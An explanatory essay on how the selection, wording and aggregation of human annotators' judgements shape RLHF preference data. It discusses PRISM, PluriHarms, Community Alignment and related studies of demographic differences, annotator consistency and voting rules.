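The way a developer selects annotators can pass on its outlook even when the guidelines are neutral. For example, a screening test might have 20 comparisons, of which 15 have a clear answer and five depend on contested values. If the pass mark is 75% agreement with the researchers, or 15 matches, a candidate who shares their values can get five of the clear cases wrong and still pass, while one who disagrees with them on all five contested cases must get every clear case right.

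OpenAI's screening, with its soft 75% cutoff, was less mechanical than this, but part of it concerned sensitive speech, and reasonable people disagree about which speech is sensitive. A developer that wanted to test only how careful annotators are could use comparisons on which people with very different values already agree.

Some evidence suggests that the screening didn't change the broad result. OpenAI's unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did. That is reassuring about general quality, because GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, but it is weaker evidence about contested cases, where both answers are competent and the choice depends on values.

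Coyne argues that screening annotators for agreement makes sense only if they are meant to extend the designers' judgement. If a company wants to learn what the public finds offensive, removing people who disagree with its staff defeats the purpose. He also warns that if a company screens and corrects its annotators but presents their labels as independent, it may appear to share responsibility for harmful answers with them even though it has kept control. He calls this "responsibility laundering".

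He complains more mildly that Anthropic's Slack channel for crowdworkers weakened their independent judgement. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems. If that was its main use, it probably had little effect on the labels.

### Can a different question change people's choices?

Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues ran randomised experiments on this, using a simple driving game instead of a chatbot. Players lose one point per move, gain one for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these scores, then compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Because the researchers knew what counted as success, they could study how people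 turned that goal into choices.

People can judge a clip by the points it earns or by the quality of the driving. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. In clip A, the vehicle makes three moves away from it and picks up two coins, for a score of −1. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. Clip A scores higher, but it leaves the vehicle 13 moves from the destination, with a best possible final score of 36. Clip B shows better decisions, because it leaves the vehicle only seven moves away, with a best possible final score of 40. The paper calls the first standard partial return and the second regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible play.

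The researchers tried to move participants towards one standard or the other, and compared their choices with those of a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards points in the clip | Shift towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to apply the standard | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
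| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

In the first experiment, seeing the numbers changed participants' choices even though nobody told them to use the numbers. Teaching participants the standard also changed their choices within the same game. When they had to apply it to a new game, only the simpler standard had a clear effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder one tired people out, and note that the control group already tended to judge by the quality of decisions.

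The last experiment in the table most closely resembles rewording a guideline. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked to choose the path with "better immediate outcomes" or the one that "reflects better decision-making". Only the wording about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect, which the researchers describe as relatively small.

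They then added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, and asked ten people which path they would prefer "to start with". They hoped this would make people focus on where the vehicle ended up. Instead, the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of its decisions. Someone who rewrites a guideline could also change how annotators judge in a way they didn't intend, and would not notice without a control group.

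Choices that fit the intended standard better usually produced better scoring rules for the game, but the rules derived from the choices of people who had learned to judge by points in the clip did comparatively poorly. The groups were small in every experiment except the first. The p-values measure how surprising the differences would be if the intervention had no effect, not how many choices it changed.

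The larger limitation is that participants judged sequences of decisions, while most preference data for chatbots concerns single answers. For single answers, the difference between points earned so far and good play largely disappears. So we can't tell from the experiments how much asking annotators a different question would change their choices between a warm reply and a brisk one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed a goal without changing the goal itself, and they could check people's choices against scores they had set for the game. Conversation has no such correct scores for qualities like tact. If a developer rewords its question and the labels change, the new labels may show more clearly what annotators value, or the new wording may have led annotators to apply the developer's standard.

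Annotators' answers may also depend on what they think the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they wanted it to follow. For example, an annotator who prefers brisk advice for herself might choose a warmer reply when she remembers that the model will talk to strangers.

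## Do people from different backgrounds judge answers differently?

Guidelines and hiring tests push annotators towards the same choices, so ordinary preference data is weak evidence about differences between groups. Studies that recruit people of many backgrounds and let them judge as they like provide better evidence. They find differences by gender, politics, religion and region, but most are modest, and people within any one group disagree a great deal.

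### PRISM: what people talked about and which models they preferred

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Their UK and US samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and they spread the remaining participants across world regions. The full sample still leaned white, Western and educated.

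Participants first completed a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI. Most then had six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100. Nobody gave them guidelines on what made an answer good. They then continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. The dataset links every rating to the person's survey, so researchers can compare the ratings of different groups.

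In the survey, most participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average score for that was 54, and individual scores varied widely (standard deviation 26).

Kirk and colleagues then looked at whether people from different backgrounds raise different subjects. They sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how a person's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of raising each one. About 11% of the estimates were statistically significant, at a threshold where we would expect 1% by chance. Women and non-binary people asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often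 than Americans. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same things. Of the clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would have made them. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Even when people asked the same question, they differed over which answers they liked.

The models' rankings also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 came second overall but dropped four places among US participants. Meta's Llama 2 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. These models date from 2023, so the rankings are out of date, but they show that a company testing its model in one region could misjudge how much people elsewhere will like it.

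However, changes in rank can exaggerate differences. Several models had similar scores, so a small change in ratings could move one of them past many others. Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings based on 100 participants chosen at random, regardless of background, were noisy, so some of the seven-place shifts could be due to chance.

A more practical test is to let one group choose a model for everybody. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 people from the US sample, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited others. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white people did slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole but worse for non-white participants, so a choice can be better on average and still be worse for a minority.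 No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model was people's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

### Half the participants asked for truth, and they meant different things

The PRISM survey also asked participants to write a few sentences telling an AI how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 responses by the values they mentioned. Participants most often asked for an AI that was truthful (49%), followed by one that was kind, friendly or supportive (23%). Usefulness, politeness and safety were each requested by just over a fifth.

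These figures probably understate how much people agree. Participants wrote about 40 words on average, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. On the sliders, most people said factual answers were important. The sorting also involved a lot of judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately on a sample of the responses (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

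People who asked for the truth often meant different things by it. Most only used words like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted all sides of an issue so that they could decide for themselves. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned scientific methods such as peer review. Others wanted the AI to tell them unpopular truths and ignore political correctness. *PRISM-X* (2026), which also groups people's stated preferences, likewise separates truthfulness as a character trait from factual accuracy, impartiality and naming sources.

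On many questions these demands lead to the same answer. An expert consensus and a survey of all sides will give the same boiling point for water, for example. The demands lead to different answers when a large part of the public distrusts the experts. In one PRISM conversation, a participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. Such an annotator could sincerely follow a guideline to "reward truthful answers" and still choose the opposite answer from a colleague who trusts medical authorities.

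### How much does a person's group tell us?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked for differences between groups. Participants with a postgraduate or professional degree were 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely. People from Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, which included admitting uncertainty. The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and tested many combinations, so they present these results as ideas for further study.

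One of the clearest differences was that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to ask for a kind or supportive AI. Even so, gender is a poor predictor of whether an individual made this request. If half the sample were men, an overall rate of 23% would mean that about 17% of men and 29% of everyone else made it. Someone who assumed that a particular woman had made it would be wrong about seven times in ten. On these figures, gender accounts for only about 2% of the variation in who made the request.

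Ratings of actual answers also differ by background. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that some would be objectionable. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings for emotional awareness were about 27% higher among conservatives than liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than white participants.

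These differences are smaller than the percentages make them sound. The percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and appear to describe the odds of giving a higher rating. If a woman has a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, 18% lower odds give a comparable man a 45% chance. If a white participant has a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, 44% higher odds give a Black participant a 59% chance. Gaps of this size could matter over thousands of labels, but the groups' ratings still overlap a lot.

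Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Ali and colleagues measured how much members of each group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Women and men both scored 0.38. Liberals scored 0.39, conservatives 0.33, white participants 0.35 and Black participants 0.44. So a developer that hired one conservative to represent conservatives would learn mainly what that person thought.

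*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gaps between groups. The researchers checked how often each of nine existing reward models preferred the same answers as PRISM participants, then compared the group each model matched best with the group it matched worst.

| Participants grouped by | Gap between best- and worst-matched groups, across nine reward models |
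|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |

The gaps for religion are large enough to matter but the hardest to interpret. Comparing only the two most extreme groups exaggerates the differences, especially when some groups are small, because a small group can end up at an extreme by chance. One reward model had a 10.1-point gap between religious groups that was compatible with chance (p = 0.22), while another had a smaller gap of 7.3 points between locations that was not (p < 0.001). These gaps also don't measure how much the groups disagree with each other. A reward model could match Christians and Muslims equally often even if they preferred different answers, or match one group less often because its members rated less consistently.

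Country was a weak guide to which answers people preferred in a much larger survey. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose between four answers. One was a language model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposing values and the third was balanced.

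Most of these sets varied along one of two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues found that these dimensions, though well known for describing how countries differ, did not account for significant variation between countries in which answers people chose. People varied widely within each country. Most were near the middle, but a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values.

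This suggests that hiring a few annotators from each country would be a poor way to capture the range of human preferences, because most of that range exists inside each country. Indians and Italians may still have different values on average, but national differences that appear in surveys about God or divorce may hardly matter when someone wants help planning a trip. Demographic quotas are useful, though, because they can stop a developer from leaving a group out altogether and make it possible to discover a group difference where one exists.

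### What happens when a model learns from one group?

Differences in ratings matter for a finished model only if they change its answers. To test whether they do, Ali and colleagues used DPO to train versions of seven language models on different groups' ratings. They used the same number of ratings from each group, then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the trained models' answers for toxicity or emotional awareness.

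| Groups compared | How their ratings differed | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated answers as less toxic | Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated answers as more emotionally aware | Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness |
| White and Black participants | Black participants rated answers as more emotionally aware | Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness |

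All three differences were statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues describe them as roughly three to five percentage points. Training on the full set of toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the women's and men's models. Replacing the individual ratings with a majority vote, a data-processing decision that few people outside the company would hear about, made a difference of 0.084, which was also larger than the effect of the choice of group.

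Models trained on ratings from the groups that saw more emotional awareness in the answers scored lower for it. One plausible explanation is that these groups needed less from an answer to consider it emotionally aware. If someone already finds an answer emotionally aware, training on her rating would change the model less.

The scoring method may also explain the result. GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of emotional awareness to all the models, and that standard may be closer to the one white and liberal participants used. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might then get lower scores from GPT-4o-mini but seem better to Black users. The researchers found 85% agreement between the automated scores and human experts, but that doesn't show whose standard the experts shared. A better test would have members of each group compare the finished models without knowing whose ratings had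 trained them.

The consistency across seven models shows that the results don't depend on one model's design. But all seven learned from the same participants, so we can't tell whether ratings from a new set of women and men would produce the same difference. The prompts also all concerned gender, where we might expect women and men to differ more than they would on other topics.

One small experiment, reported on an online forum, tested whether a model can pick up a national outlook from neutral conversations. The experimenters trained four copies of a very small language model on PRISM's unguided conversations, each with about 600 pairs of answers from a single country (the US, the UK, Chile or Mexico). They then asked each copy questions from international opinion surveys. No copy reliably matched its own country's opinions better than those of the other countries. On a similarity scale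 from 0 to 1, the American and British copies matched their own countries better by about 0.02 and the Chilean and Mexican copies matched theirs slightly worse, but all four results were compatible with no effect. All four copies came closest to American and British opinion, perhaps because the model's earlier training mattered more than a few hundred preferences.

The two copies differed slightly in style. The American one used more colons and the British one more question marks. But a classifier used to tell their answers apart was right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

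Neutral conversations may still be able to transmit values. Zhang and colleagues' work suggests that the likely reason for the lack of effect is that PRISM's answers are too similar. They had GPT-4o consistently choose the opening answers in PRISM that were closest to a particular set of values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on these choices barely changed. When judges compared them with the original model, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended values more strongly in only about half of their answers. When the researchers replaced PRISM's answers with a more varied set, that share rose to between 70% and 90%. If GPT-4o, consistently favouring one set of values, could barely change a model using PRISM's answers, a few hundred choices by ordinary Chileans probably couldn't either.

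### Which differences matter for training?

People disagree about an AI's style, but these differences are fairly easy to accommodate. About 15% of PRISM participants mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of those, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't, and one called the idea "very creepy". No single default would suit them all, but many participants made their requests conditional, asking, for example, that an AI never sound human unless the user requests it. A developer can largely meet such requests by training a model to change its style when users tell it to, which makes the default less important.

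Safety judgements are harder to leave to the user, because some safeguards exist to stop users from getting what they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 11% of participants mentioned such guardrails, with 65% of those in favour, 23% against and the rest ambivalent. One participant described a model's refusal to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. An annotator who imagined a bigot making that request might well prefer the refusal, while one who had come out to such a parent herself might consider the refusal harmful. Ali and colleagues' results suggest that such differences can affect the finished model, even if only slightly. Developers collecting safety ratings therefore have good reason to check who supplies them.

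We would expect people to differ most on contested moral and religious questions, but they often have no chance to show it in ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four answers she is shown are secular, a devout annotator can only choose the one she dislikes least, which may be the same one an atheist would choose.

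Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models the everyday requests in their survey and sampled sets of four answers. On average, only 15% of the sets contained any answer that leaned towards traditional values. In English, almost all the answers were secular and favoured self-expression, and only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range of those answers. Recruiting more religious annotators would do little to change a model trained on choices between answers like these.

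As a remedy, they asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how often people disagree about the same choice. In PRISM, by contrast, participants wrote their own prompts, and usually only one person judged each set of answers.

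## Do the recorded answers express values at all?

Comparing labels across groups makes most sense if each person would give much the same label when asked again. Survey researchers have doubted since the 1960s that answers are this stable, because people who are asked for an opinion usually give one, even if they had none before. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' choices reflect preferences at all before debating how to combine them.

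### What survey researchers found

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often barely related, suggesting that many of them had no stable opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically. An annotator who has to choose between two AI responses may not have that option.

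Other answers do express a preference, but one that people form on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this as constructing a preference, and the result depends on what the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when an outcome is described as "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality", although the two mean the same thing (a framing effect). The order of the options can matter too. People may even choose A over B but rate B higher when they score each one separately. This reversal is a problem for AI developers because some datasets record choices, others record ratings, and developers often convert the ratings into choices.

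People can also understand the same question differently. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in everyone who answers it. "Which answer is more helpful?" may lack this property, since one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference data may suffer less from these problems, because choosing between two answers on a screen can be more concrete than giving an opinion on a distant policy. Practitioners also know about the problems, and Lambert's course on RLHF teaches that preferences drift and depend on context and framing. How much of the data this affects is still an open question.

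### One person, one answer, different scores

Most preference datasets can't be used to answer that question, because annotators rarely judge the same thing twice. PRISM, which uses scores from 1 to 100, happens to contain some repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had rated answers to nearly identical messages. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

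That figure overstates the problem. The messages were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the answers were identical in only 65. In the other pairs, people may have given different scores because they were scoring different answers. The researchers kept only the 44 cases in which the message, the answer and the model all matched. They sorted these cases, in which scores differed by 35 points on average, into four categories.

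| Category | Why the researchers chose it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | They could see nothing to have a preference about | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | There were several reasonable ways to judge the answer | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person seemed to have misread the answer or the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
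| Genuine but unsettled preference | The topic was contested and both scores were moderate | A reply agreeing with a user's condemnation of people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The categories are the researchers' interpretations, as they acknowledge. They classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a stable preference anyone might have about it. They present the close match between content and category as evidence for their scheme, but the match partly results from how they sorted the ratings.

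The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, all of them about small talk or factual questions. Only four cases involved ethical or political topics, and none of those was a non-attitude. PRISM therefore gives little reason to think that people rate answers about religion or politics at random. Random ratings of greetings add noise to the data, but they don't involve values.

The greeting's scores may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants rated several answers at once, so a plain greeting might score low next to a warmer one and high next to a garbled one. Participants also couldn't see the number they were giving, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings.

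Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they rated, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% above. In an appendix, they find a similar rate, 55%, in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, but they don't explain how the two pools are related. The larger pool may include pairs of different answers to the same message, which the task requires participants to score differently. Four answers make six pairs, so the opening messages of PRISM's 8,011 conversations alone could supply up to about 48,000 such pairs.

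*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a small retest. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 59% when they had first called an answer only "slightly better", and it works out at 74% for the rest. The researchers decided to test models only on comparisons in which people had called one answer "much better".

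People could repeat their answers 68% of the time for very different reasons. Suppose, ignoring ties, that they lean towards one answer in every comparison and pick it 80% of the time. They will pick it twice in 64% of comparisons and reject it twice in 4%, for a total of 68%. Now suppose they have a firm view in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%. Their random choices will match half the time, so the total is again 68%. Every label carries some information about what people prefer in the first case, but most labels carry none in the second. Distinguishing the two cases would take several repeats of each comparison, not just one retest.

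### Does rewording a request change how harmful it seems?

The other dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), asked 100 people in the US to rate 150 requests to a chatbot by how harmful it would be to answer them helpfully. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about how to traffic children. Participants placed the other requests according to their own values. Safety training relies on similar judgements, though these ratings are not preferences between answers.

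Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar requests and found seven. One researcher judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. For these three, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

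In the other four pairs, the researcher judged one request more harmful, but participants rated the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher in 8% of cases. The paper also reports that 36% of all ratings in the seven pairs differed by at least 15 points, but that figure is less informative because the researcher expected a difference in four of the pairs.

Wording mattered much less when the request was plainly harmless. Only 5% of people gave very different ratings to two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, compared with 24% for the reactor requests and 22% for two requests about finding weaknesses in software. But the two software requests may not be equivalent. One specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps, so a careful person could reasonably consider the second more dangerous. With only three pairs,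 one doubtful match considerably affects the result.

### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency skews the data in a particular direction. When they split the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They also report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of the requests.

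The researchers used "consistent" in an unusual sense. They had language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, then measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of her ratings and counted a low ratio as consistent. But the requests within a theme differ, and Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen requests that ranged from harmless to very harmful. An annotator who notices those differences will give more varied ratings.

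Suppose two annotators each rate five requests about crime, ranging from mild to serious, and five harmless requests on other topics. Both give the harmless ones 10. The first annotator gives every crime request 90, so her ratings don't vary within the theme and her ratio is 0, which is perfect consistency. The second gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and her ratio is about 1.1, slightly worse than random. The first annotator's ratings average 50 and the second's average 30, so the "consistent" annotator is 20 points stricter, although neither has contradicted herself. This effect could explain part of the 13-point gap in the real data.

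The 18.6% figure has problems too. The researchers obtained it by repeatedly drawing panels of five annotators and taking a majority vote. According to the appendix, verdicts changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both tests. The appendix also doesn't describe a comparison with halves chosen at random. Because so many of the requests are borderline, we would expect some verdicts to change whichever half a developer removed.

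Even if the figures are right, they don't show that filtering improves the data. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether doing so would help.

Filtering would also change whose judgement counts. A developer that kept only the "consistent" half of these annotators would get a stricter standard of harm, and a model trained on it would probably refuse more requests. Nothing in the data shows that the stricter standard is the right one. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings, while Ghafouri and colleagues found no personal trait that predicted inconsistency well. The filter therefore might not remove any particular demographic group, but it would remove many lenient people. The developer would in effect be deciding how permissive its model should be,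 even if it described the filter as a quality check.

Tests that use true repeats are fairer, but they can still favour some outlooks over others. A person who finds the reply about Kanye West admirably balanced but slightly evasive may score it differently on different days, while someone who dislikes West may give it the same score every time. A strict consistency filter would drop the first person, who may have thought harder about the question, and keep the second.

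### Is it all just noise?

Developers could reply that random errors average out, which is largely true of non-attitudes. Suppose three quarters of the people who have a view prefer a warm reply to a brisk one, but half of all labels are coin tosses. The warm reply will still win 62.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap between the replies' scores falls from 1.1 to 0.5, so the reward model underestimates the strength of the preference but still ranks the replies correctly.

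Averaging doesn't remove errors that many people share. The reworded reactor request received an average rating 15 points lower than the original. If the two requests are equivalent, hiring more annotators would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely. Developers can cancel out some shared errors, for example by randomising which answer appears first. Wording effects are harder to cancel out because every request has to be worded somehow.

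A more technical reply is that better statistical models can handle these problems by estimating how reliable each annotator is or how difficult each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues object that different kinds of response need different treatment, since developers should discard non-attitudes but might keep constructed preferences and interpret them cautiously. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction. This point seems weaker, since a model could include a term for how strict each annotator is. But their first objection holds for most existing data, because if each person judges each item only once, no model can distinguish an individual who was torn from one who had no opinion.

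Inattention is the simplest explanation for the inconsistency and probably accounts for some of it, but most PluriHarms participants were evidently reading the requests. Participants typically spent about an hour on the task. Li and colleagues removed eight of the original 108 for failing attention checks, and the remaining 100 gave clearly harmful requests an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7.

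The pattern across pairs also counts against random clicking. A random score is more likely to be over 30 points away from a rating near 0 than from one in the middle of the scale, so random clicking should have made large gaps most common on the harmless Goldman Sachs questions, but those questions had the fewest. Hurried reading could still explain the gaps, because someone who skims is more likely to misjudge a technical request about a reactor than a question about a chief executive's degree.

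To check how consistently annotators answer, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add about 5% to the cost. Their suggested 15 to 20 repeats per person would show roughly how stable the answers are across a whole dataset, but they are too few to judge individuals. With 20 repeats, someone who gives the same answer 68% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option that annotators can use without penalty.

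### When people consistently mean different things

Asking annotators the same question repeatedly can't reveal that they understand it differently. Suppose one annotator thinks a helpful reply to the user panicking about a presentation should calm the user, so she always picks the sympathetic reply. Another thinks it should give clear instructions, so he always picks the brisk one. Both would pass every consistency test, and they might even agree that the sympathetic reply is more soothing and the brisk one is clearer. The dataset would record a disagreement about which reply is better, though they may differ only about what "helpful" means.

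*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also found that individual annotators were consistent but disagreed with one another, though they were judging similarity rather than expressing preferences. They rated how similar pairs of answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, their ratings never moved by more than one point. But different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning (0.33 out of a possible 1). They agreed better about similarity of form (0.61), which probably leaves less room for interpretation.

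Annotators may also choose different categories of harm without holding different values. In the labelling for *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), which used answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, one annotator called an answer harmful and another called it unhelpful, though they may have disliked it equally.

Developers can look for such differences by asking annotators how they interpret the criteria, or by splitting "helpful" into narrower questions about accuracy, clarity and comfort. They can also test whether people from different groups who answer most questions alike still differ on a particular one, which suggests that the groups understand it differently. If people only understand a word differently, the developer should rewrite the question, whereas a developer who finds that they want different things from a chatbot might let them personalise it.

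Survey designers routinely deal with such problems. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgements. They find that current practice falls short of that field's standards for construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure), for defining the population whose views the data should represent, and for how developers aggregate and interpret the answers.

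They argue that RLHF is also a form of content moderation, because it determines what a model may output. When annotators are only applying a company's judgement, it doesn't matter if they have no opinion of their own. But if the company trains them until their labels are consistent, the consistency mainly shows that they have learned its rules.

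## Whose judgement prevails when annotators disagree?

Even annotators who are sure of their preferences often choose different answers, but a reward model has to give each answer a single score. Any method of turning their choices into scores acts as a voting rule because it determines whose choices win. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats annotators as voters and majority voting as only one of many rules a developer could apply.

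The choice of rule for settling disagreements affects a lot of data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Leaving aside pairs where people had at most slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Most disagreements came from things like length, format or a vague request. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of disagreements in the first dataset and 24% in the second.

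### A small gain for most people and a large loss for the rest

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out.

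Suppose answer A omits the grants and answer B includes them. A is better than B by 1 for 60% of students, but worse by 10 for the other 40%, because they never learn how they could afford college. If all the students pick the answer that serves them better, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in A's favour. But the average effect of giving everyone A instead of B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

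If the 40% lost only 0.1 each, the average effect would be +0.56, but the labels would be the same. So nobody can tell from these labels whether A does more good than harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. They also show that the learned order will normally match the order of average benefits if the hidden differences between annotators add the same kind of random variation to every answer. The grants example doesn't meet this condition because one answer matters far more to some students than to others.

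Ignoring how strongly people feel has some merit because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A developer that wants to measure intensity has to collect more information. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, two comparisons per person instead of one can, under certain conditions, reveal the mix of preferences in a population, and the time people take to choose also partly indicates how strongly they feel.

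### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose a user asks for comments on a poem, and annotators compare three replies: blunt criticism, criticism mixed with praise, and pure praise. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them blunt, mixed, praise. The other 40% rank them mixed, praise, blunt.

The blunt reply beats the mixed one by 60 to 40. But if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the mixed reply gets the highest score. It wins 40% of its comparisons with the blunt reply and all of its comparisons with pure praise, for an average of 0.7. The blunt reply wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, for an average of 0.6. Pure praise averages 0.2.

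The Borda count ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the other candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks answers in this way when it combines choices across a "hidden context", which is anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is judging or which instructions they received.

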